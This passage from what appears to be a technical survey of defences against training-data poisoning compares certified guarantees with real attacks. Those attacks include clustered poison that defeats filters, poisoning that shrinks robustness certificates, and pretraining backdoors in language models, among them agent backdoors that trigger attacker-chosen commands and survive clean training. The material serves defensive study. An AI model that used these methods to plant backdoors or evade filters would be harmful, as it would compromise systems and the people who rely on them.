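All these certificates cover only the fine-tuning data. Every base model starts from the same pretrained parameters, so a backdoor from pretraining would be present in all 20 or 500 models, and voting could not remove it. Souly and colleagues planted such backdoors with 250 documents, and further training on clean data weakened them only somewhat. To certify a response against 250 inserted documents, partition voting would need at least 500 models, each pretrained from scratch on a separate 0.2% of the data.

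Models from independent developers offer another route. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, combine k models, of which at least s are safe, without needing to know which ones. The method requires each model to report how likely it would be to write a given response, and has three steps:

1. Pick a model at random and let it write a response.
2. Average the s lowest probabilities that the models give this response, and divide by the average over all k. Accept the response with this probability.
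3. After a rejection, start again. Abstain after R rejections.

Suppose two of five models contain a backdoor and write a certain harmful response half the time, while the three safe models write it 0.01% of the time. The average of the three lowest probabilities is 0.01% and the average of all five is about 20%, so the method accepts the response 0.05% of the time.

Kalai and colleagues prove that the probability of a harmful output is at most R times the average for the s safest models. With R = 10, the limit in the example is 0.1%. The bound holds for any set of harmful outputs, so the defender does not need the list of them that validity requires. An attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in more than k − s models to defeat the bound, or at least three in the example. That is less reassuring if all the developers collect their training data from the same poisoned web pages.

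The method also needs the safe models to give similar probabilities to the same responses. Let Z be the average of the s lowest probabilities, added up over all possible responses. The chance of abstaining is then

(1 − Z)^R.

With R = 10 rounds, the probability of abstaining is 11% if Z = 0.2 and 99% if Z = 0.001. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that even harmless language models may overlap very little. Raising R reduces abstentions but weakens the safety bound in proportion. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) tries to improve this trade-off by recording the acceptance probabilities of rejected responses and excluding models that appear unsafe for the task.

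## How certified robustness differs from empirical robustness

Unless a prediction is immune to poisoning, there is a smallest number of training-set changes that flips it. Call this number m. A sound certificate can only cover fewer than m changes, and a successful attack must use at least m, so

certified radius < m ≤ size of the cheapest attack found.

Suppose a proof covers eight changes and the smallest known successful attack uses 40. Then m, the smallest number of changes that can alter the prediction, is between nine and 40. The proof may be loose or the search for attacks may have been poor, and the defender cannot tell which from these figures. A better proof or a better attack would narrow the range without any change to the model. Steinhardt and colleagues could judge how tight their bound on the average loss was because their algorithm also produced an attack that nearly matched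 it.

If an attack with 40 changes fails, m could still be 10, because a different set of 10 changes might work. Claims of empirical robustness usually rest on failed attacks like this one.

### Bounds from both sides for linear classifiers

*On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* computes a lower and an upper bound for two-class problems in which the attacker can only flip labels. The attacker knows that the victim will train a linear classifier, but not by what method. The study therefore replaces m with a flip count that does not depend on the training method, namely the smallest number of flips after which some linear classifier fits every training label and gives the test input the class the attacker wants.

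Deciding whether the flip count is below a given threshold is NP-complete. The proof starts from the vertex cover problem, which asks for the fewest points in a network that together touch every link. Each point becomes a training example with one label, and each link becomes an example with the other label. The smallest successful set of flips then has the same size as the smallest cover. A fast exact method for linear classifiers would therefore give a fast way to solve vertex cover and every other problem in NP.

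The study computes the lower bound by splitting the training set into parts, solving each part exactly with an integer program and adding the results. If three parts need 0, 2 and 1 flips, the whole set needs at least 3, because no classifier can do better on a part than the best classifier for that part. The bound is often zero, since a linear classifier can usually fit any labels on a part with fewer examples than features.

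For the upper bound, the study adds enough copies of the test input, all with the wanted label, to outnumber the training examples. It then trains a classifier as usual and counts the original labels it gets wrong. The table gives averages over the test inputs for seven of the 15 datasets. The last column shows how often a classifier retrained on the flipped labels predicted the wanted class.

| Dataset | Training labels | Lower bound | Upper bound | Wanted class after retraining |
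|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 0 and 4 | 1,404 | 0.03 | 10.8 | 17% |
| Letters, D and O | 1,335 | 0.68 | 38.2 | 55% |
| SST, film reviews as word counts | 6,920 | 0.96 | 1,758 | 99% |
| Loan applications | 11,200 | 111 | 3,548 | 93% |
| Essays, features from a language model | 11,678 | 0 | 351 | 22% |
| Emo, features from a language model | 11,678 | 560 | 2,153 | 97% |
| Census Income | 80,136 | 87 | 2,542 | 33% |

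The gaps are wide, and the averages don't show how much inputs differ. On Census Income, the median lower bound is zero label flips, but the bound exceeds 500 for 5% of the test inputs. By contrast, flipping two of the 1,404 digit labels is enough for some linear classifier to misclassify one particular zero as a four.

The last column shows that the upper bound describes what some linear classifier could do, but the victim's training may not produce that classifier. The flip count can also be higher than an attack needs, because it includes every label that a linear classifier would get wrong anyway. On SST, an older attack that uses knowledge of the victim's model needed only 67 flips on average, and the retrained classifier predicted the class the attacker wanted 61% of the time.

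Suppose the best linear classifier makes 60 mistakes on the clean labels, and the best one that assigns the target the class the attacker wants makes 100. The flip count is 100. But an attacker can flip 20 labels that the first classifier gets right and the second gets wrong, which brings both to 80 mistakes. One more such flip leaves the second with fewer mistakes, so 21 flips may be enough against a learner that minimises mistakes. Even the lower bound therefore does not certify an ordinary training run.

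### Filters that passed earlier tests

Koh and colleagues examined five filters that remove suspicious examples before a linear SVM trains on the rest. Two were the sphere and slab filters. The other three respectively discard examples that a first model fits badly, examples far from their nearest neighbours, and examples that lie outside the main directions in which the data vary. Each filter removed 5% of every class. None of the existing attacks they tried defeated any of the filters, so all five would have appeared sound to a defender who tested only those attacks.

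They then designed attacks to account for the filters. The attacker can add up to 3% poisoned examples, sees the clean training data and the test set, and knows how the defender trains. Since the attacker may not know which filter the defender will use, an attack counts as successful only if it substantially raises the error against all five.

The attacks place many poisoned examples close together. A filter that detects isolated points misses them, because each has several others beside it. Clustering does not weaken the attack either. Koh and colleagues prove that when a filter accepts a fixed, convex region, two distinct points, one in each class, can have any effect on an SVM that a more varied set could have. The sphere and slab filters are harder to fool by clustering, so the attacks place the points within those filters' limits.

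| Dataset | Error without attack | Error with 3% poison |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | 0.7% | almost unchanged |
| Dogfish | 1% | 8% |
| Enron | 3% | 24% |
| IMDB | 12% | 29% |

The result on MNIST-1-7 agrees with the certificates of Steinhardt and colleagues, which had already ruled out serious damage there at this level of poisoning. On Enron, a basic gradient attack, the kind used in most earlier work, never raised the error above 10%. The filters and the data were the same, so the difference between 10% and 24% comes from the strength of the attack.

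Even tests with these stronger attacks can greatly underestimate the danger. With 30% poison on MNIST-1-7, the gradient attack of Koh and colleagues raised the error by 7.5 percentage points, while Steinhardt and colleagues had earlier raised it by 39 with a method designed for the slab filter. Koh and colleagues suggest that they may have tuned their attack badly, or that gradient methods may work poorly with so much poison. A defender who tested only the gradient attack could not tell from the result that a much larger increase was possible.

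Empirical results also depend on computing time. One of the new attacks first picks a bad model and then looks for poisoned examples that would make training produce it. It took 27 seconds to reach 17% error on Enron, while the gradient attack took 286 minutes. A filter could therefore withstand an hour-long test with the gradient attack even though a different algorithm can defeat it in under a minute.

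Koh and colleagues found that stronger regularisation, a plausible defence against poisoning, can make a model more vulnerable, because the model is then less able to fit the few poisoned examples without changing its other predictions.

### How a true certificate can mislead

A stronger attack cannot refute a sound certificate, but people can still misinterpret what it guarantees. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certificates as researchers now present them may provide "more security theater than actual security". They define certificates for test-time attacks, where a certificate gives a distance around an input within which the predicted class stays the same. Several of their points also apply to poisoning, though not all in the same way.

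Cullen and colleagues mainly argue that a wrong prediction can also have a certificate. If an attacker has already altered an image, the certificate applies to inputs near the altered image and guarantees that the prediction stays wrong for them. The neighbour-vote filter likewise certified a wrong prediction after an attacker inserted 40 emails. Cullen and colleagues conclude that only the absence of a certificate gives a user reliable information. That conclusion is too strong when a defender can limit the attacker by other means, such as a cap on the emails each account can contribute.

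Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates can help attackers. At test time, an attacker can submit a series of altered images, read the radius for each, and avoid searching where the radius rules out success. A poisoner usually has no such feedback, because the defender computes the radius for the poisoned data only after the attack. However, if the defender publishes the radii and retrains regularly, a poisoner can target the inputs with the smallest radii in the next round. An attacker who knows the training data and algorithm, as most proofs assume, could calculate the same radii anyway. Keeping the radii secret therefore hinders only weaker attackers, and the guarantee holds whether or not they are published.

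A mismatch between the certificate and the attack is at least as serious for poisoning. Cullen and colleagues show how a guarantee shrinks when the attacker measures changes differently. For an image with 784 pixels, a certificate might cover any change with a Euclidean length below 0.5. An attacker who changes every pixel by the same amount reaches that length at

0.5 / √784 ≈ 0.018

per pixel, which is hardly visible. The noise-based certificate of Weber and colleagues covers a whole training set at once, so the effect is much stronger. Spread over the ten million pixels of MNIST-1-7, its limit of 1.23 allows a change of about 0.0004 per pixel, or a tenth of one grey level. Certificates that count examples avoid this problem.

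The remaining concern is that organisations may drop other protections once they have a "guarantee". Cullen and colleagues argue that this complacency could outweigh the benefit of partial protection, in reply to the view that some protection is better than none. They draw a parallel with differential privacy, where a formal guarantee can become advertising. They offer no measurements of whether people behave this way, but they call for research on how the presentation of certificates affects what users expect.

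### Poisoning a model to shrink its certificates

Certificates against test-time attacks are computed for a model that has already been trained, so an attacker can undermine them by poisoning the training data. Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2020), in *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?*, did this to image classifiers certified by the method of Cohen and colleagues. They made hard-to-see changes to training images of one class and left the labels correct. They chose the changes that would most reduce the average certified radius for that class.

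The table shows results for CIFAR-10 ship images under three training methods meant to increase certified robustness. The radius is the length of the change to a test image. The accuracy columns show the share of these images that are classified correctly and have a radius above zero.

| Training method | Average radius, clean | Average radius, poisoned | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
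| Adding Gaussian noise | 0.52 | 0.06 | 85.8% | 26.8% |
| MACER, which maximises the radius | 0.59 | 0.38 | 83.8% | 72.4% |
| SmoothAdv, which trains on attacked images | 0.50 | 0.27 | 78.8% | 55.8% |

Poisoned images designed against one method also reduced the certificates of the other two. Each certificate is still correct for the poisoned model, but its guarantee is much smaller.

A smaller radius could mean only that the proof had become looser. Mehra and colleagues checked this by altering test images to fool the model trained with Gaussian noise. The average change needed fell from 1.75 to 0.13. The certificate's lower bound and the attack's upper bound had both fallen, so the model itself had become less robust. To rule out this kind of attack, a certificate must cover changes to the training data and the test input together, as those of Hammoudeh and Lowd do.

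### The case for empirical defences

Certified defences against poisoning lose accuracy or require a lot of computation. Splitting the training data into even three partitions greatly reduced accuracy on ImageNet, and other methods train hundreds of models. A filter needs little more computation than one ordinary training run, and the loss of accuracy can be small.

Some empirical defences also work well against attacks far larger than any certificate covers. Mehra and colleagues ran older poisoning attacks, which earlier work had designed against ordinary training, and measured accuracy on the target class in CIFAR-10:

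| Training method | Clean data | Data poisoned by the older attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 92.7% | 0.4% |
| Adding Gaussian noise | 88.8% | 88.4% |

The noise lowered accuracy on clean data by about four percentage points and prevented almost all the damage. It had no proven guarantee against poisoning, and the attack that Mehra and colleagues designed to defeat it succeeded. Still, many real attackers reuse known methods, so a defence that stops those methods is worth having even if an expert could defeat it.

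For large language models, certificates that cover pretraining do not yet exist, so defenders have to use methods without proofs, such as continued training on clean data. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack succeeded almost every time at first, and its success rate declined slowly over at least 1,700 further training steps on clean data. The rate of decline depended on how they had mixed the poison into the data, in a way they could not explain.

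A different backdoor survived clean training almost intact. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned the pretraining data of models that later became agents able to run commands on a computer. The trigger was meant to make the agent run a command the attacker had chosen. The researchers then trained the models on clean instructions, clean preferences and clean practice tasks, in that order. In the largest model, the attack's success rate after each stage was 92.0%, 91.3% and 92.7%. A defender who had tested clean training only on the language-switching backdoor would have overestimated how well it protects against others.

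Ordinary performance tests also failed to reveal the backdoor, because the poisoned agents did about as well as clean ones on normal tasks. Hu and colleagues recommend, but did not test, checking an agent's actions before they take effect, for example by restricting its permissions or asking a person to confirm risky commands. These checks do not depend on how the model acquired the behaviour, so they can help no matter how many documents the attacker planted. They are better suited to harmful commands than to harmful advice, which does its damage when someone reads it.

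### Certified budgets beside real attacks

Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to attack a language model at every model size they tested. In fine-tuning, too, success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Larger datasets therefore give an attacker more places to hide the same amount of poison.

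A count is not the right measure for every kind of damage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied how poison affects a language model's general quality, without any trigger. They measured the relative rise in perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts clean text. The rise was roughly

C × ε^a,

where ε is the poisoned share of the training data and C and a are constants for a given model and stage of training. A standard argument predicts a = 2, since the poison shifts the parameters in proportion to ε and the loss near its minimum grows with the square of the shift. The fitted values of a were not whole numbers, and they changed with model size and training time. For general quality, then, the share of poison is what counts, as in the bound of Steinhardt and colleagues on average loss. Most pointwise certificates count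 changes instead, so the attacks to compare them with are backdoors.

The next table compares median certified radii from partition voting with the attacks. All the certificates cover inserting or altering whole examples. The share given for each attack is a share of the training text.

| | Number of changes | Share of the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Certified: CIFAR-10 | 9 | 0.018% |
| Certified: GTSRB | 20 | 0.051% |
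| Certified: tool calls by a fine-tuned language model | 248 | 0.5% |
| Certified: MNIST | 509 | 0.85% |
| Attack: gibberish, 600 million parameters | 250 | 0.0035% |
| Attack: gibberish, 13 billion parameters | 250 | 0.00016% |
| Attack: agent runs a command, 4 billion parameters | 2,500 | 0.0005% |
| Attack: agent runs a command, 4 billion parameters | about 500,000 | 0.1% |

Every certificate in the table covers a larger share of the training data than the 250-document attack poisons, but two of them cover far fewer than 250 examples. The shares are misleading because the certificates come from small datasets and simple tasks, or from fine-tuning, where each base model needs far fewer examples than in pretraining. Partition voting needs 500 models to certify against 250 insertions. If those models equally divided the 260 billion tokens used to train the 13-billion-parameter model, each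 would get 520 million. At the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter that Souly and colleagues used, that is enough to train a model with 26 million parameters, which would be far less capable than the original.

A smaller ensemble might resist the same attack even though its certificate would not guarantee it. With 20 partitions, each model would get 13 billion tokens, enough for about 650 million parameters. That is close to the smallest model Souly and colleagues tested, in which 100 poisoned documents failed to plant the backdoor and 250 succeeded. An attacker using the same method would need between 1,100 and 2,750 documents to control 11 of the 20 models, even if they could choose the partition for each document. The certificate would cover at most ten documents, mainly because the proof assumes that a single document gives the attacker full control of a model. However, the estimate assumes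 this particular attack, and a better one might need far fewer documents per model. The estimate is consistent with the preference-training test, in which an ensemble certified for at most about ten changes largely withstood 10% poison.

The figure of 250 is also specific to simple backdoors. Souly and colleagues left open whether more complex behaviour needs more poison, and the agent experiments suggest that it does. Hu and colleagues trained three sizes of model on the same 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They gave each agent 32 attempts at every prompt and counted a success if it ran the attacker's command at least once:

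| Parameters | Trigger made of ordinary text | Rare trigger that the attacker must insert |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Larger models were more vulnerable to the same poison. The attack became much weaker with less poison. In a single run with the rare trigger, success fell from 20.0% at the full dose to 1.4% with 2,500 documents. An intermediate dose gave 0.8%, so chance clearly affects results at this level. Because every model trained on the same amount of text, the experiments do not show whether the number of documents needed stays constant as the dataset grows.

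Finally, a certificate counts the documents that reach the training set, and an attacker may have to post many more. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that a comment planted on a web page has a 0.13% chance of getting through collection and filtering into a training corpus. Placing 250 documents would then take about

250 / 0.0013 ≈ 190,000

pages, which the study considers feasible with automated commenting. At the same rate, even placing ten documents would take about 7,700 pages. A small certified radius could therefore make this route noticeably more expensive. It would do much less against an attacker who controls a source that the developer copies in full.
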